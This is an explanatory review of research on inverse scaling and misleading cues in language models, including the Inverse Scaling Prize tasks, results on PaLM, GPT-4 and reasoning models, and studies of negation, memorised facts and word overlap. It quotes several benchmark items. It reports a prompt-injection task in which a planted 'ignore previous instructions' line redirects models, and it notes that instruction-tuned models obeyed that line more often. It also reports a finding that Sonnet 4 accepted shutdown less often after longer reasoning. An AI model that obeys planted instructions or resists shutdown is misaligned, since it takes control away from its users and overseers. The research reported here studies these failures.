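One Memo Trap item asks for a quote that ends in "heavy" and gives the opening words, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model has to choose between "heavy" and "fonder". A larger model has learned the proverb more firmly, which the organizers call a strong prior, so the instruction is harder for it to follow.

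In Modus Tollens, the model is given the premises that if John has a pet, then John has a dog, and that John doesn't have a dog. It must say whether the conclusion that John doesn't have a pet is correct. The conclusion is valid, but people often reject inferences of this form, and the organizers suggest that larger models learn the error from human text. The evidence for imitation is weak because the correct answer to every item is "Yes". Small models scored near 100% and large ones near 0%, which would also happen if the models' answer bias changed from "Yes" to "No". Items with invalid conclusions would have helped distinguish these explanations.

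NeQA adds "not" to ordinary questions, which reverses the correct answer. In one item, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". A model that overlooks the negation will confidently choose "dog". The distractor task is the easier question without "not".

Hindsight Neglect describes bets and asks whether the person made the right decision. In one item, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The expected value of the bet was

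0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70

so playing was a bad decision, despite the lucky result. Ten solved examples come before the question, all with correct answers. But in all ten, people who took good bets won and people who took bad bets lost, so the examples fit the rule "a win means a good decision" just as well as the intended one.

### Why mid-sized models score below chance

A model that doesn't understand a two-option task should score about 50%. To score well below that, it has to be doing something systematic, and this takes some ability. NeQA shows how. Let *q* be a model's accuracy on the original questions and *n* the share of negated questions on which it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, then

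accuracy on negated questions = *nq* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *q*)

The first term covers questions where the model notices the negation and knows the answer. The second covers questions where it misses the negation but also gets the original question wrong, so that its two errors cancel out. Here are four hypothetical models:

| Model | *q* | *n* | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
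| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Very large | 95% | 95% | 91% |

The medium model scores 24 points lower than the small one, even though it has more knowledge. Accuracy recovers only when the model begins to account for the negation, so accuracy follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, who created NeQA, tested this account on a larger version of the task in *Beyond Positive Scaling* (2023). They measured the two skills separately in GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned versions. Accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily with model size. The ability to tell a negated question from the original stayed low and then rose sharply, and the rise came at a smaller size with instruction tuning or a more helpful prompt. The base GPT-3 series showed inverse scaling with a plain prompt, U-shaped scaling with a hint, and steady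 improvement when the demonstrations included worked reasoning. These curves are probably cleaner than usual, because the 100 test questions came from a set that larger models clearly answered better in its original, un-negated form.

The same decline can occur within a single training run. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's base models at different points in pretraining and found that accuracy on NeQA and Hindsight Neglect fell as training went on, at every model size.

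Prompt Injection shows the opposite curve. The model must copy or capitalize sentences, one of which tells it to ignore its previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarfs. The smallest models couldn't even copy the sentences. Results improved with size until the models could follow the examples, then worsened as they began to follow the planted command. Improvement among smaller models therefore may not continue in larger ones.

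### Hindsight Neglect compared with HANS

In both tests, a cue that usually works conflicts with the rule the tester intends. In MNLI, sentence pairs with full word overlap are usually entailments, and in the Hindsight Neglect prompt, every winning bet is a good decision. The outcome is also a reasonable cue outside the prompt, since good bets win more often than bad ones. A model may therefore have learned to use it partly from pretraining, just as a prompted model may already favor overlap when it is tested on HANS.

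The tests differ in how easy the cue is to detect. Even DA, one of the older designs in the 2019 HANS tests, could detect that two sentences shared all their words, and it got only 2% of the non-entailment items right. A model has to connect each story's outcome with its label to detect the cue in Hindsight Neglect. The HANS models may therefore have started at the bottom of the U-shaped curve, which would explain why larger models have mostly improved on HANS but at first got worse on Hindsight Neglect.

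In every Hindsight Neglect test question, the outcome contradicts the odds, so a model that always follows the outcome scores zero. The comparable figure for HANS is accuracy on the non-entailment items alone. Hindsight Neglect's design makes reliance on the cue easy to see, but a model could score 100% by answering "no" after every win and "yes" after every loss. The equivalent strategy would fail on HANS's entailment items, which make up half the set.

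### Scaling up to 540 billion parameters

The largest models in the contest used about a fifth of the training compute of the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the winning tasks on four sizes of PaLM using the contest's own prompts. Four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, six showed U-shaped scaling and one improved steadily. The table shows results for the ten tasks scored by accuracy. The last column gives the largest model's accuracy when it was shown one example with written reasoning.

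| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend | 540B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped | 97.1% |
| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped | 32.5% |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped | 89.0% |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped | 82.5% |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped | 98.1% |
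| Modus Tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped | 100.0% |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | Inverse | 83.4% |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse | 71.4% |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | Inverse | 52.2% |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Positive | 64.5% |

The fourth inverse task was Prompt Injection, which Wei and colleagues scored by loss, which is higher the lower the probability the model assigns to the correct text. Loss rose from 0.3 for the smallest model to 2.2 for the 62B model, then fell to 1.7. This is also a partial recovery, so the number of U-shaped tasks depends on how much recovery one requires.

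McKenzie and colleagues replied that the largest PaLM still did worse than the smallest on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA. The same is true of Modus Tollens, so Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs are the only U-shaped tasks on which the largest model did better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues make much the same point in their discussion of limitations. The disagreement is mostly about what the label "U-shaped" suggests. PaLM's results show that performance can fall with size and then improve again, but for most of these tasks they don't show that size had solved the problem by 2022.

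The average over the ten tasks fell from 53% for the smallest model to 36% for the 8B model, then rose to 56% for the largest. The largest model's lead over the smallest depends on Repetitive Algebra, a task on which PaLM never showed inverse scaling. Without it, the largest model averages 52% and the smallest 56%. Modus Tollens, where the correct answer is always the same, accounts for 10 of the 16 points lost between the two smallest models. The smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the initial drop reflects more than the number of parameters.

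A single demonstration changed the trend on all four inverse tasks to U-shaped or flat, but accuracy also depended on the choice of demonstration. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest PaLM got 24.4% right when Wei and colleagues gave each question a different random demonstration and 0.2% when they used the same one throughout. On Hindsight Neglect, they added a solved question whose outcome contradicted the odds. This raised the 62B model's accuracy from 44.8% to 62.5% but the 8B model's only from 20.0% to 21.3%, so a counterexample in the prompt seems to help only a model that can work out what it shows.

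Written reasoning raised the largest model's scores on most tasks, and by far more than it raised chat models' scores on HANS. PaLM's score on NeQA rose from 40% to 89%, but its scores on Sig Figs and Repetitive Algebra fell. The scoring method also changed, from comparing the options' probabilities to looking for an exact answer in the model's text. The smallest model's score on Memo Trap fell to 4.5% with reasoning, probably because its text often contained no usable answer. Some of the steady improvement with size in this condition therefore comes from larger models following the format better.

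### What instruction tuning and GPT-4 changed

The organizers tested two series of models that had received further training meant to make them more useful to the person giving instructions. OpenAI trained its FeedME versions of GPT-3 on model-written text that human raters scored highly. Anthropic trained its models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the outputs people are predicted to prefer.

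Both series made inverse scaling worse on Resisting Correction, where the instruction is to repeat the input. They also had the worst results among large models on Prompt Injection, probably because a model trained to obey instructions is more likely to obey the planted one. Their accuracy on Modus Tollens collapsed with size, as it did for the base models, and they too ended below chance on Into the Unknown.

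FeedME helped on some of the other tasks. Its largest model scored above zero on Pattern Match Suppression, where every large base model scored zero. On NeQA, the FeedME models' performance fell and then rose with size, while Anthropic's RLHF models fell below chance. FeedME models also showed signs of recovering on Hindsight Neglect, and on Repetitive Algebra they mostly improved or recovered with size, while the GPT-3 base models got worse. The organizers did not put their questions into the dialogue format intended for Anthropic's RLHF models, which may have disadvantaged them.

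OpenAI supplied results for GPT-4 and an early RLHF version of it on five tasks. Both models were nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra and did well on Into the Unknown, where every earlier model series had ended below chance. Results on Pattern Match Suppression were mixed. Both models scored below chance on Memo Trap, and GPT-4 did worse there than every GPT-3 model. OpenAI separately reported 100% accuracy for GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy had fallen steadily across three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5. Because GPT-4's size is unknown, these results can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

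*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on nine of the eleven tasks, leaving out Sig Figs and Prompt Injection. All three models stayed above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were close to perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The models still made some errors on Memo Trap, where Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering, while o3 and o4-mini improved with more reasoning. These models are more than a year old, and no one seems to have published a rerun on the strongest models of 2026.

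### Small models that beat large ones on ordinary tests

Entrants built the prize tasks to make larger models fail. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for similar failures in standard benchmarks. Across 31 models and 1,485 problems, small models beat large ones on 115 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28 points, while large models did better on 715. Hakim attributes the large models' failures on the 115 problems to overly long answers. In a follow-up test on those problems, large models gained 26 points when told to answer briefly, and the small models' lead shrank from 44 points to 15.

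The selection of problems weakens this argument. With so many problems and noisy scores, small models will lead on some by luck, and that lead will tend to shrink in any second test. Brevity may still have helped, but a fairer test would compare it with another harmless change of prompt, on problems chosen with separate data.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller open-weight model beat a larger one on part of a benchmark of questions about images. With chain-of-thought, the smaller model's typical lead disappeared. The larger model came out ahead in 101 cases, but the smaller model kept a clear lead in 96. The 375 cases were a minority of all the comparisons, and the paper only conjectures that plausible wrong options mislead larger models more.

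Average scores can also hide differences between individual questions or models. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grow, performance on the hardest questions falls and then rises, while performance on the easiest rises, dips and rises again. These trends can partly cancel out in a test that mixes easy and hard questions, so a flat average is weak evidence that no cue is misleading the models.

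*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained repeatedly on a counting task. As the models became wider, average accuracy fell and then rose, yet among the runs that reached at least 50% accuracy, wider models always did better. The average fell because runs became less likely to succeed at all. The PaLM curves have only one model at each size, so they can't rule out this kind of random variation between training runs, which also made identically trained copies of BERT score very differently on HANS.

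### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

A reasoning model can also use more computation without being larger, by writing a longer chain of thought before it answers. Gema and colleagues built tasks on which longer chains of thought made the answers worse. They tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4; o3-mini, o4-mini and o3; and the open-weight models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

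The study varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled set-up, it told the model how much reasoning to do, from none or little up to a large budget. In the natural set-up, it let the model decide, collected five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The controlled set-up is better evidence that length itself does harm. Comparing responses to the same question in the natural set-up removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a model may still write more because it has already gone wrong.

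In the simplest tasks, the model must count two things, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains up to five irrelevant probability statements or pieces of Python code. The answer is always 2. With the probability statements, Opus 4 was nearly perfect without extended reasoning and fell to between 85% and 90% with it. With the code, it fell to about 80%. In the controlled set-up, all three Claude models became less accurate with more reasoning. The o-series models didn't, and with the code their accuracy rose, though it stayed below that of Opus 4. DeepSeek-R1 declined in the natural set-up, from 70% to 30% with five probability statements, but not in the controlled one.

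The insertions that lowered accuracy looked like material for a calculation, and the models often returned to them in their reasoning after considering the simple answer. Irrelevant text alone doesn't explain the decline. Remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points, and accuracy held up on ordinary school arithmetic even with simple distracting facts added.

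A problem can mislead models by resembling a familiar one. In another version, the question resembles the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Some models named the paradox in their reasoning and then applied its mathematics. Adding irrelevant statements raised accuracy in the controlled set-up, most clearly for o3, presumably because they made the paradox harder to recognize. As in Memo Trap, the models did worse because they recognized something they had learned.

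Gema and colleagues also had the models predict students' grades from data about their habits. Study time predicts grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Results for the other models were mixed. Giving the models 8 or 16 solved examples nearly eliminated the problem, except for o3-mini. Unlike the examples in Hindsight Neglect, these came from a random sample of students, so they showed which features predicted grades.

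The two set-ups need separate treatment because they gave different results on logic puzzles. In the natural set-up, longer responses were less accurate for all nine models. When Gema and colleagues asked for more reasoning, however, accuracy mostly rose or fluctuated. In their longest responses, the models often tested one arrangement after another and questioned earlier deductions, so these responses may have been long because the models were making no progress.

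Reasoning length made little consistent difference on most of the study's 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes. The main exception was a set about being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for o3.

On the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, more reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. Gema and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning and larger size bring out different weaknesses. This is plausible, but the models were already close to perfect on several of these tasks, so they had little room to improve with more reasoning.

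### Later tests of longer reasoning

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found a similar decline on 11 established datasets after adding distracting text to the prompts. Accuracy fell as the models' reasoning grew longer. Distractors written to resemble the question lowered scores the most overall. They reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0, while random documents reduced it to 70.8. The effect varied greatly by task. The same model lost only 4.5 points on competition mathematics problems but dropped from 84 to 33 on questions that require combining several documents.

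Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable. Distractors resembling the question lowered the average score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 44% and that of the 30-billion-parameter model by 41%. They lowered the score of a small Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 by 81%, compared with 34% for DeepSeek-R1. These percentages are relative to each model's starting score, so the same drop in points is a larger percentage for a model that starts lower.

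Longer reasoning can be unhelpful even without distractors. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without giving them access to sources. More reasoning did not reliably raise accuracy, and it often led models to attempt questions they would otherwise have declined, and they got many of them wrong. Some models invented details to support an early mistake. In other work, reviewed in *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), models reached the right answer but then changed it and followed a longer, wrong line of reasoning.

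Training can make longer reasoning improve accuracy instead of reducing it, at least in models that answer questions about sound. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that an untrained model's accuracy collapsed with longer reasoning, and that ordinary reinforcement learning gave erratic results. When the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with reasoning length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for unnecessary reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

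## Cues that HANS does not test

The sentences in HANS describe anonymous people doing ordinary things to one another, so a model can't answer the items using facts from its training data. This makes HANS a clean test of word overlap, but a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles sentences that involve such facts, or cues other than shared words.

### Remembered facts

Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise doesn't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three models judged entailment separately from truth. The models were the base models LLaMA 65B and PaLM 540B and the instruction-tuned GPT-3.5. In the main dataset, Levy/Holt, both sentences of a pair contain the same two names or nouns and differ only in the phrase that links them. Half of the 1,784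 test pairs are entailment.

McKenna and colleagues first asked each model whether each hypothesis, on its own, was true, false or unknown. They took "true" as a sign that the model's training text supported the hypothesis. They then replaced the linking phrase in every premise with a random one that fitted the same kinds of noun, which made nearly every "entailment" answer wrong. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not.

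GPT-3.5 still answered "entailment" on 41.3% of the pairs whose hypothesis it had labeled true, compared with 18.8% of the others. The ratio between these rates was 2.2, compared with 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Two of the three models had no instruction tuning, so the tendency must come from pretraining. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%. In a manual check, 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the hypothesis. These pairs inflate the error rates, but they could explain the gap only if they were heavily concentrated among the hypotheses labeled true.

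A second experiment kept the linking phrases and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is just as valid for Helsinki and Granny Smith apples. McKenna and colleagues report recall, which is the same as *E*, the accuracy on entailment items, and precision, the share of "entailment" answers that are right. With equal classes, these also give the accuracy on non-entailment items:

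1 − *N* = *E* × (1 − precision) / precision

For GPT-3.5 with the original names, this is 0.923 × 0.376 / 0.624 = 0.556, so *N* is 44%. The table compares the original names with random names common in news text.

| Model | Names | Entailment items | Non-entailment items | Balanced accuracy | "Entailment" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | original | 68% | 66% | 67% | 51% |
| LLaMA 65B | random | 54% | 74% | 64% | 40% |
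| GPT-3.5 | original | 92% | 44% | 68% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 | random | 55% | 75% | 65% | 40% |
| PaLM 540B | original | 76% | 72% | 74% | 52% |
| PaLM 540B | random | 52% | 78% | 65% | 37% |

GPT-3.5's balanced accuracy fell by only 3 points, so the fall in recall that McKenna and colleagues emphasize does not show a collapse in its ability to draw inferences. The familiar statements had mostly made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "entailment", whether or not the inference was valid, and the new names removed this effect. Only PaLM became much worse at distinguishing valid inferences from invalid ones. Rare names lowered GPT-3.5's recall less than common ones did, to 66.5%. Perhaps a model has learned enough about Helsinki to be less likely to accept that the city exports apples, but too little about rarely mentioned places for their names to affect its answers.

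The harm is clearest when memory and the correct label disagree. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model that has only memorized the second fact will label this pair correctly. But it will also wrongly label the reverse pair as entailment, because it has memorized that Google bought YouTube. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect discrimination scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the pairs where memory gave the right label and 10.8 on the rest. PaLM scored 79.1 and 31.5. GPT-4's score also dropped substantially in a smaller check that used the other three models' judgements of which hypotheses were true.

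The models also relied on how common the linking phrases were. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and inferences usually run from the specific to the general, as from "sprint" to "run". A model can therefore often be right by answering "entailment" when the premise has the rarer phrase. When the premises were random and placeholders such as "location X" replaced the names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" if the premise had the rarer phrase. HANS can't test for this because its hypotheses reuse the premise's words.

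All of these models are several generations old, but the 2025 tests with nested clauses suggest that at least Claude still relied partly on plausibility when it answered without reasoning.

### Repeating the answer to the question without "not"

None of the three HANS heuristics concerns the word "not". Larger models at first did worse on the negated questions of NeQA, and models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" The second question has many correct answers, and a model only has to avoid "Madrid".

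The 105,048 pairs come from six existing datasets about real facts, invented worlds and images. Each pair contains a question and a version negated with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". The table shows how often each model answered the original question correctly and how often it then gave the same answer to the negated question.

| Model | Correct on the original | Repeated under negation |
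|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |

In the Gemma family, larger models repeated their original answer less often. When models changed their answer, they nearly always gave something of the right kind, such as another city. Repetition was more common when a model was more confident in its original answer, and when that answer was the model's stock reply to negated questions of that type.

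Remembered facts can't be the whole explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 65% of the time on questions about an invented world with made-up names, and 26% of the time on one set of questions about images.

These rates probably overstate how often negation misleads models in ordinary use. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake. Yoon and colleagues filtered out questions with unclear meanings, and three of them checked a sample by hand, but a clear, grammatical question can still be one that nobody would ask. It would help to know how often people answer "Madrid" when they read such questions quickly.

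### What happens to "not" inside a model

A model that answers "Madrid" may have missed the negation, or it may have processed it and still preferred the usual answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues separated these possibilities in six open-weight models. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain prompt, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a", and the same prompt with "not", with two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "mammal". The models preferred the right answer 92% to 97% of the time with the plain prompts, but only 45% to 58% of the time with the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%.

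Zhou and colleagues also measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction, even if not far enough to change the answer. Suppose a model favours "frog" over "mammal" by 4 units of log odds in the plain prompt and by 1 unit in the negated one. It would still answer "frog", but the pair would count towards sensitivity. Sensitivity was between 95% and 98% for all six models.

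They then looked for what was keeping the model from giving the correct answer. The models are transformers, in which attention heads carry information from earlier words to later ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, early heads carry information about "not" to the word it negates. Heads around layer 14 then bring the combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. For "not gas", the output of these heads favours "solid". Disabling them made the model worse at negation. Disabling heads slightly later, around layer 17, made it better, because those heads promote the answer that usually goes with the negated word.

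| Model | Negated prompts, intact model | Later attention disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen 3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

With this intervention, the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, even though the scores use the starting layer that worked best for each model. Zhou and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that it largely recovers the expected behaviour. The intervention does show that later attention causes part of the problem. In saved versions of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts dropped early in pretraining, then partly recovered and levelled off, which suggests that the shortcut develops early in pretraining.

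Yoon and colleagues explain the failures differently. In Gemma 3 12B, negation weakens the heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens neurons that favour a stock alternative, such as "Paris". Both changes also occur when the model fails, but they are smaller. One head's attention to the words that identify the answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% in successful cases, but only from 38% to 17% in failures. Doubling the change in selected neurons stopped the model from repeating itself in about 41% of the failed cases.

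The two accounts differ on whether a separate shortcut overpowers the negation or the negation's effect is too weak. Both could be true, since the studies used different models and different kinds of prompt. In both accounts, the word "not" changes the model's internal state in the right direction even when the answer is wrong. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. The 2020 experiment that added subject–object swaps to BERT's training data also supported this conclusion.

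If the ability is present, training should bring it out without teaching the model much that is new. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make larger corrections when its original answer was more confident. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the training dataset, and from 47% to 85% on the other five datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved similar rates, but mostly by teaching the model stock replies. On the training dataset, the most common answer to each type of question made up 92% of its replies. A tester who checked only whether the answer had changed would have counted this as a success.

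### Everyday associations

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. As in Memo Trap, a familiar response conflicts with what the prompt requires, but here the prompt does not state the requirement.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied this in three ways. They first compared the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive" for a trip to a car wash, as the distance rose from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that accounted for the need to have the car there would favour driving at every distance. For comparison, they asked the same question about a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense.

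No model did this for that reason. In all seven, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for the car wash as for the coffee shop, and the need for the car only lowered it by a roughly constant amount:

preference for walking to the car wash ≈ preference for walking to the coffee shop − constant

Qwen3 32B, for instance, favoured driving to the car wash only at 2 kilometres or more, and to the coffee shop only at 5 kilometres or more. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to recommend driving to the car wash at short distances, but it only weakly preferred walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. A small push towards driving was therefore enough to give the right answer. Judged on the original question alone, it would have seemed to be the only model that understood the problem.

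A broader test gave 14 models 500 prompts with other cues, such as a low price, and other hidden requirements. The models averaged 84% accuracy when a hidden requirement applied. They did worst, at 61.5%, when some object had to be at the destination, and scored 82% to 93% on the other kinds of requirement. On 19 scenarios with cues of three strengths, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest.

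These scores have the same weakness as accuracy on HANS's non-entailment items alone, because a model that always chose the cautious option would do well. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces an object too heavy to carry with one that is easy to carry. The results below are for five of the ten models, each asked seven times per scenario.

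| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 83% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 69% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 61% | 71% |
| Human raters | 96% | 90% | 93% |

All ten models erred more often by applying a requirement that was absent than by missing one that was present, which is not what the car wash example suggests. The models did still make the car wash error on requirements of the same type, where they averaged 73% and GPT-5.4 scored only 47%. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to select scenarios on which people agreed.

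Prompts meant to improve the models' reasoning rarely helped. Li and colleagues tested three such prompts, including ones that used step-by-step reasoning and a list of preconditions, on four models. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved the difference between the two conditions, by 4 points. A fourth prompt told the model to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable. It left DeepSeek R1's accuracy almost unchanged when a requirement applied, but made the model impose absent requirements 31 points more often. The Abstract Meaning Representation graphs had a similar effect on GPT-4o.

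Scoring could also create the error. When Li and colleagues told a judge model about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in scenarios where the requirement no longer applied.

### Word overlap in a model's representations

A model that answers HANS items correctly may still represent sentences with shared words as similar. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, looked for this in the vectors, or lists of numbers, that each layer of a model computes for a sentence. They took a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence with similar words but a different meaning. In one set, the first sentence describes a child holding a spoon and looking at a cupcake. The paraphrase mentions the same two actions in the opposite order. In the third sentence, the child is holding the cupcake and looking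 at the spoon.

A layer passes if the vectors of the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. With random vectors, a layer would pass one time in three.

Rizwan and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The two versions had nearly the same success rates up to about the middle layers. The instruction-tuned versions improved faster in later layers, but they still often failed on sentences like those about the spoon and the cupcake. Instruction tuning therefore seems to reduce the influence of shared words in later layers without removing it. Models trained specifically to represent meaning had the same difficulty. They were almost perfect when the third sentence named a different person or place, but did poorly when only a colour, a size or a relation had changed.

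Overlap had the most influence around the middle layers, where a simple classifier also had the most trouble recovering the exact words from the vectors. This suggests that the model retaining the exact words does not fully explain the influence of overlap.

This can matter directly in software that compares vectors. In 64% of cases, BERTScore, which measures summary quality by comparing vectors, gave a text with many words from the document but the wrong content a score at least as high as the real summary's.

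The finding's implications for answers to HANS items are much less clear. The distance between two vectors combines all their differences, whereas an answer may depend on only a few of them. Two vectors could agree in 99 of 100 respects and differ in the one that records who holds the cupcake, and a later layer could use that one difference to answer correctly. Rizwan and colleagues caution that showing what information a layer contains does not establish how the model uses it. They also computed a separate vector for each sentence, whereas a model given an NLI prompt reads the premise and hypothesis together and can compare them word by word.

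The reverse inference is also unreliable, because the models Zhou and colleagues tested carried the information about "not" and still gave the usual answer. To test whether overlap in the vectors affects behaviour, someone would have to alter the part of the representation that reflects shared words and check whether the model's answers on HANS change.
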